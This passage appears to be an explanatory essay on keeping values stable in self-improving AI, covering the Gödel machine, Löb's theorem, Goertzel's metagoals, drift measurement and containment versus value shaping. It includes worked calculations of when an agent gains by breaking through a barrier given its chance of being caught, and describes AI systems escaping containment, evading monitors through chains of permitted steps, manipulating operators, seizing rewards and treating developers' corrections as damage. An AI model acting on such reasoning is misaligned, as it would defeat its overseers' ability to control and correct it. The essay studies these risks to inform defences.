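Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to keep powerful AI systems from improving themselves, because they will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build other agents to run the improved code for it. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro calls self-improvement a force of nature and points to the $8 billion industry that helps people improve themselves. He concludes that it is "better to just accept it" and make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

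The size of that industry is weak evidence about machines. "Hopeless" also looks too strong for current language models, since a sentence or two of instructions counteracted most of the tendency in Hoscilowicz's test. But the advice is sound even if the drive is weak, because developers are asking AI systems to improve themselves anyway and need systems that keep their values when they do.

The talk includes little about how to build such systems. In 2014, Omohundro proposed the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. Developers would start with systems limited enough to prove mathematically safe, then use them to help build slightly more powerful ones. They would repeat this process, with high confidence in safety at every stage.

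The plan's main advantage is that nobody has to judge a superintelligence safe in one step. But a proof covers only the property stated in it, so proving that a system never exceeds its memory allowance doesn't show that it is honest. Small risks also add up over the stages, as they do over a series of self-modifications. If the systems have to prove their own successors safe, they run into a problem in logic that appears even when the successor is an exact copy.

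### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a self-improving system based on proof in 2003. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, for example by playing chess, and the other searches for proofs.
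2. The designers supply axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its utility function and what they know about the environment.
3. The proof searcher works through possible proofs systematically. It is looking for a theorem that switching to some new program now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.
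5. If the new program includes a proof searcher, the search begins again.

The comparison in step 3 matters because a rewrite that looks good now might prevent a better one later. Suppose a chess machine has 1,000 games left and wins 60% of them. A rewrite would raise this to 65% but delete the proof searcher to free memory. If the machine keeps searching, it will find a different rewrite after 100 games that raises its win rate to 70%. Deleting the searcher now gives 650 wins, while continuing gives 60 + 630 = 690. To make the first rewrite, the machine would have to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. This is false, so the machine will never prove it if its axioms are correct.

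The machine evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. This makes the design attractive for keeping values stable, but it would keep a badly specified utility function just as stable.

Proof is also such a demanding standard that a Gödel machine might never change its own program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to a system's inability to work out all the later effects of such a change.

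A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the designers of a proof-based agent must assume probabilities for different environments and for the reliability of the agent's memory. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. For example, if the axioms put the chance of a power failure during a rewrite at one in a million when it is actually one in ten, the agent can prove that a disastrous rewrite is worthwhile.

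Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep the name but replace proof with testing, and a test can measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement. A score can be an equally poor guide to whether an agent has kept its values.

### The Löbian obstacle

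Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in formal logic in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering building a more capable successor with the same rule and the same axioms. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is meant to think of things the agent can't. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since the two share their axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

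A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Let φ be any statement, and let □φ mean that the agent's axioms prove φ. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove

□φ → φ,

then they also prove φ. So the agent can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements it can already prove.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence, ψ, which says: "if the axioms prove this sentence, then φ is true." Suppose the axioms do prove □φ → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

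1. If the axioms prove ψ, they also prove that they prove it.
2. Together, ψ and the fact that the axioms prove ψ imply φ. So if the axioms prove ψ, they prove φ.
3. By assumption, if the axioms prove φ, then φ is true. So if the axioms prove ψ, then φ is true.
4. But that is exactly what ψ says, so the axioms have now proved ψ.
5. From steps 3 and 4, φ follows.

This argument works for any statement φ, including "deleting every backup is safe" and "1 = 2". An agent that could prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy could therefore prove anything, so its proofs would not be evidence that a statement is true.

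The result is odd, because an exact copy of the agent is no less reliable than the agent itself. This method can't certify copies or successors even when they are safe, so its failure to certify one doesn't show that it is dangerous.

The problem extends beyond mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once agents can reason about their own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

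### Partial ways round the obstacle

One workaround is to give the agent stronger axioms than its successor. If the agent has all the successor's axioms plus another stating that whatever they prove is true, it can trust the successor's proofs. But the successor must then build something weaker still. An agent that starts with ten such extra axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can approve a chain of ten successors, and the last of them can't approve even a copy of itself. This makes the approach poorly suited to self-improvement, which is supposed to make each generation more capable.

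*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent would consider the successor's conclusions one at a time, which is easier than vouching for all of them in advance. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean improving only the part that reasons and leaving the part that acts unchanged. The unchanged part would limit how far the agent could improve. It would also have to resist the influence of a reasoning part much smarter than itself.

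A 2025 post, *Working through a small tiling result*, removes the obstacle in a simple case. ("Tiling" means that a property carries over from each version of an agent to the next.) In its example, people ask a program whether it would like some chocolate, or show it another program and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. They want every program in the chain of successors to say yes to chocolate.

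The obvious rule is for a program to accept a successor only if it can prove that the successor and all later successors will take the chocolate. Because of Löb's theorem, a program with this rule can't accept a copy of itself. The post therefore redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors it can prove good in the same sense. Such a program has to show in advance only that there will be a proof each time, not that every future proof will be right. With this rule, the program accepts its own copy.

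The post calls the solution brittle. The program would still reject a good successor that accepted a proof that a proof exists instead of the proof itself. Chocolate is also an easy value to check, since anyone can tell whether a program has said yes.

A commenter on the post suggests accepting a high probability, rather than certainty, that the value survives. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the value, the chain almost certainly loses it eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the value has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. Each generation would then have to be twice as reliable as the last, even though it would also be harder to understand.

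*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also drops the requirement of certainty. It requires only that a system approximately trust its successor over a limited period. The system therefore doesn't have to prove itself sound, but a change that does its damage just after the period ends would still meet the requirement.

### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. This has drawn some researchers away from proof-based approaches. One commenter in the forum discussion *seeking collaborators* lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and require solutions that look less suspicious.

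Demski and colleagues sketch three such results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Ordinary agents sometimes have reason to rewrite themselves to make sure they keep a commitment, like the agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate. An updateless agent would retaliate if committing to it in advance would have been a good idea, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

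The simplest result is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Suppose it is considering rewriting itself today so that it will refuse a risky trade tomorrow. It could instead take the same outward actions today without changing itself, then refuse the trade tomorrow. If its reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, both plans are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

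This proof establishes stability, but its assumptions remove most of the reasons for self-improvement. It assumes that only outward behavior matters, which excludes the benefits real agents get from thinking faster or using less memory. It also assumes that the agent can choose its response to every situation in one calculation, and such an agent has nothing to learn from a better version of itself.

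Demski and colleagues recognize the second problem. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which is that an agent should be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded, had made this a research topic. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions.

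An agent that decides one situation at a time fits the principle better, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to having chosen red the other time, then red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it chooses red whenever p is above two-thirds, although choosing green twice would pay more. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. The second result assumes that these failures don't occur.

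The third result comes closer to real trust. The agent knows how its future self will make decisions but not what it will decide. To prove that the agent has no reason to interfere, Demski and colleagues assume that each rewrite changes only one future response and can't trigger further rewrites. They also assume that the agent expects its future choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

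*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, no rewrite will look more than ε better than leaving itself alone. So a small error doesn't grow within a single decision. But the agent could still make a bad change that looks better by less than ε. The error also has to shrink toward zero as the agent learns, for every future response that a rewrite might alter.

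Demski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in more realistic versions. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences. The theorems cover when an agent would leave itself as it is, but not yet when it could safely become more capable.

### Human wishes as the goal

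All these methods protect whatever values an agent starts with, so the starting values have to be right. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an initial AI that people design to improve itself. In 2004, he proposed giving such an AI the goal of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes this as the values people would converge on if they were better informed, more rational and more reflective, and repeatedly discussed and revised their values together.

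The proposal suits a self-improving system well because the goal stays the same while a more capable AI can work out more accurately what the goal requires. If the AI is wrong about what people would want, it has a mistaken belief and a reason to correct it. Designers also don't have to write today's moral opinions, including the mistaken ones, permanently into the system.

The proposal's main difficulty is that nobody has defined the extrapolation precisely enough to build it. The answer could depend on what people learn first, how long they reflect, and which changes count as thinking better rather than becoming someone else. For example, reading a history of slavery before an economics textbook might lead someone to different views than reading them in the opposite order. If a designer chooses the wrong procedure, the error is in the AI's goal rather than its beliefs, so the AI would protect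 it.

People's wishes might also fail to converge. Suppose that however much people learn and reflect, a third of humanity ranks three possible futures A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" means that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but a very powerful AI affects the future even when it does nothing.

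Goertzel suggests that AIs could approximate the idea by working out their values in close collaboration with diverse communities. He acknowledges that this gives more motivation than precise guidance. One practical advantage over a fully specified seed AI is that people could object along the way.

### Goal stability as a goal

Another approach is to make an agent care directly about keeping its goals. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed a design that developers could wrap around many different AI systems, with a powerful but specialized AI to estimate probabilities. He argued informally that such a system might radically improve its intelligence and still keep its initial goals. He wanted the system to be "probably beneficial; and almost surely not destructive." An informal argument can't support much confidence in "almost surely", particularly when a specialized program has to estimate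 the effects of a system that may become far more intelligent than it is.

Goertzel's 2024 paper adds "metagoals", which are goals about how an agent's other goals may change. The simplest says that each change in the agent's goals should be smaller than the one before. If d measures the distance between two sets of goals, then

d(next, current) < c × d(current, previous),

where c is a number below 1. With c = 0.8, a first change of size 1 could lead to further changes of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. Together with the first change, they add up to 5. The agent's goals therefore settle down, but possibly at five times the distance of the first change. With c = 0.99, the limit is 100 times the first change. An agent that makes a large mistake early on could obey this rule perfectly and stay wrong.

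Goertzel also argues that an agent with this metagoal would tend toward a single stable pattern of behavior wherever it started. This doesn't follow, because two agents can each become stable without becoming alike. Such convergence also wouldn't help designers, who need an agent to tend toward the values they intended. If an honest agent and a dishonest one were bound to end up with the same goals, the designers' choice of initial values would make no difference in the long run.

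A simple example shows what such a pull could do. Let x be the distance between an agent's present goals and the intended ones. Suppose that at each step, repair leaves 80% of the existing deviation and a new change adds 0.1:

next x = 0.8x + 0.1.

If x starts at zero, it becomes 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244. After n steps, x is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it. At 0.5, repair removes 0.1 and the next change puts it back. An agent that starts at 3 moves down toward 0.5.

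In general, if repair leaves a fraction a of the deviation and each change adds b, the ceiling is b/(1 − a). There is no ceiling if a is 1 or more. The table shows results for b = 0.1, with x starting at zero.

| Deviation left after repair (a) | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 100% (no repair) | 1.0 | 10 | None |
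| 105% (errors feed on themselves) | 1.26 | 261 | None |

After ten steps the rows still look fairly similar, so a short trial could easily miss the difference between a safe process and a runaway one.

To apply this to a real system, developers would need a way to measure how far its goals are from the intended ones, not just from the previous version's. They would need evidence that repair removes a reliable share of every kind of deviation, and a firm limit on how much deviation a single change can add. All of this would have to hold as the system became more capable. Developers would also need to know what a given distance means in practice, because a ceiling of 0.5 would be too high if that were the distance between protecting customers' data and selling it.

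Nobody can measure a language model's goals in this way, because nobody can read them in its weights. Goertzel lists a poor distance measure among seven ways his argument could fail. An agent might also put too little effort into its metagoal, a rare shock might undo years of stability, or the agent might gradually work around the metagoal as it modified itself. Goertzel doesn't claim to offer guarantees. In his most flexible version, the distance measure may also evolve. This seems especially risky, because a change in the measure alone could make the agent appear to change less and less.

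### Goals that regenerate after damage

The 2024 metagoals apply to changes an agent makes deliberately. Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (2026) extends the idea to damage, forgetting and tampering. He considers what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an agent's goal. If the goal is only "stored", as in a prompt, the deletion removes it. If the goal is "stable", the agent won't move away from it through deliberate changes but still might through damage. If the agent "possesses" the goal, its memories and habits rebuild the goal, which then controls its behavior again. A person's honesty is similar because it depends on many habits, memories and relationships rather than on one sentence in the brain.

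Goertzel says that in most current AI systems, nothing would grow back after being removed. That is true of a task that exists only in a prompt, but less clearly true of values from training. The models in Stroganov's experiment started with empty prompts and wrote honesty and curiosity into them. This shows only that the words came back, and Goertzel's definition also requires control over behavior.

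In Goertzel's scheme, an agent needs both a checkpoint that examines deliberate changes and a web of memories and connections that lets a lost goal regrow. The checkpoint alone doesn't stop ordinary wear from slowly eroding the goal, and if the agent has only the web, a single approved change could be large enough to destroy the goal. When both work, total drift stays below a fixed limit as long as repair between changes removes more deviation than the next change and any new damage add.

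More time for repair allows larger changes. In the example above, one round of repair leaves 80% of the deviation, so five rounds would leave about 33%. With five rounds between changes, each change could add about 0.34 instead of 0.1 without raising the ceiling above 0.5. The checkpoint should therefore refuse a change it would otherwise allow if the agent hasn't yet recovered from the last one. An attacker could exploit this dependence on repair without altering the goal, by using up the computing resources that repair needs. Goertzel recommends guaranteeing those resources in advance.

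One strength of the idea is that researchers can test it. They could copy an agent into an isolated environment, delete its goal or some of its memories, and time its recovery. Goertzel calls the amount of damage a goal can survive its "regenerative depth". He plans to measure it in his own software, but had not yet done so when he wrote the post.

A reader of the post objected that the measure registers any movement away from the current goal, whether the cause is damage or a justified correction. An agent with a firmly held but mistaken goal could treat its developers' correction as damage and restore the mistake. An agent that is better at keeping its values may therefore be worse at accepting improvement by others. Designers could try to exempt authorized corrections from repair, but the agent would then need to recognize them, and anyone who could imitate one could change its goals.

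### Measured drift in SAHOO

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift in a working system. They had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, answer 189 questions and revise each answer for up to 20 cycles. After every cycle, their program scored the answer and built a new prompt from the feedback. Three safeguards watched the process:

- A "Goal Drift Index" compared each new answer with the model's first one.
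- Constraint checks looked for violations such as invalid code or invented facts. The next prompt listed any violations and asked the model to fix them.
- A risk estimate predicted whether the next cycle would undo earlier gains.

The process stopped if drift passed 0.44, if the estimated risk became too high, if an answer met none of its constraints, or if quality had stopped changing. The drift index is a weighted sum of four differences between answers: meaning (38%), the statistical distribution of answers (29%), format (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Comparing with the first answer is sensible because it captures drift that builds up through a series of small changes.

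| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality at start | Quality at end | Improvement | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Performance on code and mathematics improved a good deal without violations. Truthfulness hardly improved, and 91 of its 170 violations were fabrications. Most of the gains came in the early cycles, with little drift, so Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. Their checks worked best on rules that were easy to state, such as a ban on certain code libraries, and worst on properties closer to values, such as not making things up.

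It is hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed. Sahoo and colleagues write that self-improvement without the safeguards would probably drift more, but they didn't test this. The program scored answers against the correct solutions and used those scores in its feedback, which may explain some of the gains. Sahoo and colleagues also contradict themselves on basic facts. They write that 27.5% of tasks converged before the limit, but give the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%.

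The larger problem is that the index compares texts, and a text can change a great deal while the values behind it stay the same. Suppose a model rewrites a correct program with a new layout and new variable names. The differences might be 0.05 for meaning, 0.2 for distribution, 0.9 for format and 0.5 for vocabulary, which gives an index of about 0.33. Now suppose it instead adds one line that sends the user's password to a stranger. The differences might be 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, which gives an index of about 0.03, so the harmless rewrite appears to have drifted more than ten times as far.

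The experiment also left the model's weights unchanged. Each cycle produced a new answer rather than a more capable system, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that retrains itself. In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues use the same kind of equation as the example with a ceiling of 0.5 to show that drift levels off if each cycle leaves less than 100% of the existing drift. They assume this condition for the proof and don't use their data to estimate the fraction that remains.

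A more direct test would give an agent the same value-laden choices before and after it improves itself, as Shao and colleagues did with requests for malicious code. A fall in refusals matters even if the agent's writing style stays the same. This test would still miss an agent that behaved well because it recognized the questions. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their own method might also fail against a system designed to evade it, and that it can't reveal whether the original model's values were wrong.

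## Containment compared with shaping what a system wants

Developers who can't tell whether a model's values are right can still limit what it can do. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides methods for controlling a very capable AI into two groups. Capability control, which includes containment, limits what a system can do. Motivation selection, which includes Goertzel's metagoals, shapes what it wants to do. If developers worry that the coding agent will copy customers' data, they can take away its access to the database, which is capability control, or train it to care about privacy, which is motivation selection.

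Bostrom thinks people will eventually need motivation selection (shaping what a system wants). According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument, his reason is that a superintelligence would probably see ways to manipulate the world that people haven't thought of and so can't block. This is a strong reason not to rely on containment forever, but a much weaker reason not to use it on systems that people can still outthink.

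### A simulated world with people watching

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers developing AI inside a simulated world. People would study it from outside and give it access to the real world only once they were confident that it was benign. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of an earlier talk, says Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most promising route to superhuman AI and a simulation was also the safest place for it. One of the rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows people their world is a simulation.

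If facts about people leak into a simulation, the system inside can learn how to influence them. Chalmers accepts that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be pointless, because people couldn't observe the system. He also doubts that a simulation could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. Simulation therefore works best as a way to test early systems.

A hostile account of a Chalmers talk, published by IEET, mentions another option, selecting for moral values during the simulated evolution. This would work well with containment, since the simulation would stop rejected systems from doing harm. But people can select only for behavior that looks moral to them, and a system that had worked out it was in a simulation might behave well just to get out.

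### Omohundro's argument against barriers

Omohundro's claim that it is hopeless to stop powerful systems from improving themselves rests on an argument with five premises:

1. A sufficiently powerful system takes the actions that best serve its goal.
2. Improving itself would serve its goal.
3. A barrier, such as denying the system access to its own code, makes improvement harder but leaves the goal unchanged. The system therefore has a reason to get past the barrier.
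4. A built-in aversion to changing itself is just another barrier, because the system can get the same benefit in ways that don't trigger the aversion.
5. There are too many ways around for people to block them all.
6. Therefore people can't keep such a system from improving itself.

The argument depends on the drive being strong, which is doubtful for many systems, and on getting past the barrier taking little time and carrying little risk compared with the gain. In an earlier example, an agent with 1,000 periods of work ahead could spend 10 of them improving, raise its output by 20%, and produce 1,188 units instead of 1,000. If it first needed 40 periods to get past a barrier, it would produce 950 × 1.2 = 1,140 units, so the attempt would still be worthwhile. But if there were also a 15% chance that its owners would catch it and shut it down before it produced anything, its expected output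 would fall to 969 units, less than the 1,000 it would produce by leaving the barrier alone.

In general, let b be the time needed to get past the barrier and p the chance of getting caught. The attempt pays only if

(1 − p)(T − k − b)(1 + g) > T.

The agent should not try if p is above g/(1 + g), however long it expects to run. As with the risk of losing its goal, this limit rises with the size of the gain, from about 17% for a 20% gain to 91% for an elevenfold increase. Barriers with good monitoring can therefore deter modest improvements fairly easily, but not transformative ones. A capable agent may also judge, perhaps correctly, that it won't be caught.

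Owners can do still better by offering the agent a permitted way to improve. Suppose they let it spend 10 periods on a version of the improvement that they have checked, which raises output by only 15%. The agent can then produce 990 × 1.15 = 1,138.5 units without any risk. Breaking through the barrier would gain it only another 1.5 units, so a 0.2% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it.

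How capable the system has to be to get through depends partly on how often it can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 9% chance of alerting the owners, who then stop the system for good. If it keeps trying, it has a 10% chance of getting through before they stop it. If greater skill raises the chance of success per attempt to 5% and lowers the chance of alerting the owners to 5%, its overall chance rises to 50%. With no monitoring, it will almost certainly succeed eventually, even at 1% per attempt.

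The premise about aversions is the weakest. Omohundro's example of a system that builds other agents to run the improved code shows only that an aversion to one method leaves other methods open. An agent that disliked gaining capability without permission, by any method, could not get around that aversion by building other agents. It would also want to keep the aversion if, as Omohundro argues, agents try to preserve their goals, because the aversion would be one of them.

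A broad aversion is hard to define, though. It might stop the coding agent from writing a useful debugging tool or taking notes on a project. It would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the gain from self-improvement, and developers would have to get it into the model. These are the usual difficulties of shaping goals, so Omohundro's argument is much stronger against external barriers than against aversions.

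### What a boxed agent has to gain

The best reason to use containment is that it doesn't depend on the agent having the right values. A coding agent with no connection to the customer database can't copy it, whether or not the agent cares about privacy. Containment also gives developers time to test an agent's values while mistakes still do little harm. In some designs, it can remove the agent's reason to seek power.

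Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such a design. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, a number that people use to express how satisfied they are. A very capable agent could earn the highest possible reward by seizing control of the reward itself and overpowering anyone who might take it back. Their agent, BoMAI (for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), would have no use for this kind of power. It works as follows:

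1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by showing text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
2. The work comes in episodes with a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps earn 0.
4. The agent cares only about the total reward for the present episode.

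With m steps in an episode, numbered from 0, an agent at step j therefore maximizes the expected value of

r(j) + r(j + 1) + … + r(m − 1),

where r(j) is the reward at step j.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and honest work earns 0.8 at each. After three steps, the agent could instead persuade the operator to leave and help it take over the company. Within that episode, honest work earns 8, while the plot earns only 2.4 because the remaining seven steps earn nothing. But an agent that cared about its total reward over 1,000 episodes would choose the plot if it gave the agent full control of all later rewards, since it would then expect 2.4 + 999 × 10 = 9,992.4, compared with 8,000 from honest work.

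For containment to work, the agent must also believe that outside power is useless to it, and it has to learn this from experience. It might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer, rather than the number the operator entered. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that believes its reward is the stored number might trick the operator into having someone change that number after the episode.

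Cohen and colleagues solve this by favoring models of the world that use little memory. During an episode, a model can treat the world outside the room as frozen, which should take less memory than keeping track of it. They give each model an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, using 20 extra cells makes a model's weight about a million times smaller. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

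The proof assumes that any harmful model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than a true one. The evidence for this is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. The result also covers only what happens eventually, so the agent could have dangerous beliefs in its early episodes. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems can copy its safety features.

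BoMAI's safety depends on both containment and what the agent wants. An agent in the same room that cared about later episodes would have a reason to get out. The room is still needed because an agent that cared only about the present episode could otherwise try to seize its reward before the episode ended.

The design would also weaken the reason for self-improvement in a more realistic agent, because benefits that came after the episode wouldn't count. An agent that needs 10 periods to raise its output by 20% would have no reason to do so in an episode of fewer than 60 periods. Developers could use this with ordinary AI agents by giving them short tasks and rewarding them only for the current task. But many of the most valuable tasks, such as running a research program, are long.

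### Lost usefulness and human operators

The restrictions that make a contained system safer often make it less useful too. A coding agent without internet access can't look up recent documentation or fix a live website. A system that only answers questions loses less, but people still have to carry out its advice. A company can sell more work by giving its agents more access than its competitors give theirs, so commercial pressure tends to weaken containment even when no system tries to escape.

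Any useful form of containment also involves people, because someone has to read the system's answers. In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors. If a captor took ten seconds to reply, the prisoner would have the equivalent of about 116 days to plan the next message. Vinge thought the prisoner could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to let the prisoner escape.

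BoMAI has no incentive to escape containment, but it does have an incentive to be convincing. If the operator rewards answers that seem right, a persuasive wrong answer earns as much as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because developers can notice the failure and try again. They suggest that operators could become better judges by asking, in the next episode, for the best argument against the agent's proposal. This seems too relaxed for tasks such as drug design. The agent has no incentive to hide a harmful flaw in a drug, but it has no incentive to avoid one either, and people may discover the flaw only after they have taken the drug.

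To guard against deliberate manipulation, Bostrom suggests building several slightly different question-answering systems and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This would help most if the systems failed in different ways. If they all learned from the same text and human ratings, they might all make the same persuasive mistake.

### Four questions about the two approaches

| Question | Limiting what a system can do | Shaping what it wants |
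|---|---|---|
| What must be true for it to work? | People have blocked every route the system could find | People have chosen the right values, and the system has acquired and kept them |
| How does it fail? | The system finds a route nobody blocked, or persuades someone to help | The system pursues a wrong goal, perhaps after behaving well in tests |
| Can people undo a failure? | Often, if they notice quickly and can still stop the system | Usually, while containment holds or the system accepts correction |
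| What happens as capability grows? | The same barriers become easier to pass | Right values do more good, and wrong ones do more harm |

Containment and shaping a model's values each make the other's failures easier to undo, so the dangerous case is a model that has the wrong values and can escape. Developers can retrain a model with the wrong values as long as it is contained. If containment fails, a model with the right values may do no harm, and may even tell its developers about the gap in their security.

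The risk that a model has the wrong values and the risk that containment fails probably aren't independent, so multiplying them can understate the chance of both. If each risk is 10%, multiplying gives 1%. But a model with the intended values has little reason to look for a way out, so a good record of containment may come mostly from models that never tried to escape. If a model with the wrong values had a 50% chance of getting out, the combined risk would be 5%. A company in a hurry might also neglect both kinds of protection at once.

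As AI systems grow more capable, developers have reason to begin with containment and rely more on the systems' values later. It is hard to decide when to make this change, because the evidence for trusting a system comes from its behavior under containment, and it might behave well only because it is contained. Developers can reduce this problem by loosening the limits gradually, for example by letting a coding agent read one unimportant database before it can read them all.

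### How OpenAI combines them

OpenAI relies on containment during research and shifts toward values as models move toward release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, in which the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when employees use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI reviews the safety of each model, and of the protections around it, before letting it advance a stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI tightened its requirements after its containment failed in 2026, and it now considers isolation alone too weak for highly capable models.

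A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four kinds of protection at OpenAI: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think developers can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system stops working, the most capable models' output halts automatically.

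The next stage, when employees start using a model for real work, matters most for self-improvement. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages, and OpenAI's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment from then on, although it still monitors everything its most capable models do. So a model's values matter more when it gains access to the code and systems that OpenAI uses to build later models. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI has put one such model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement.

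Monitoring single actions may not be enough, because a model could get around a limit through a series of steps that are each permitted, such as writing a script, scheduling it and giving it access to another program. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes monitoring the whole series and asking what outcome the model is working toward. This uses containment to look for evidence about goals, but the monitor must be able to understand a plan that may be more complicated than anything a person would write.

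OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for an even earlier check, in which developers document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are harder to make for AI because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

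### A speed limit on self-improvement

Developers can also limit how soon a model works on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes such a limit as one of five principles for legislation. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Under the proposal, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until it had existed for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait.

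This is a form of capability control aimed at self-improvement that developers assign. It relies on the company following the rule, not on a barrier that the model can't get through. It becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a company takes 120 days to build each model, a 60-day wait lets the newest one help with only the second half of the work on the next. If the company takes 60 days, the newest model can't help with its immediate successor at all. Companies might try to avoid the limit by making many small upgrades, none of which counts as significantly more capable.

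*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would cause an estimated delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

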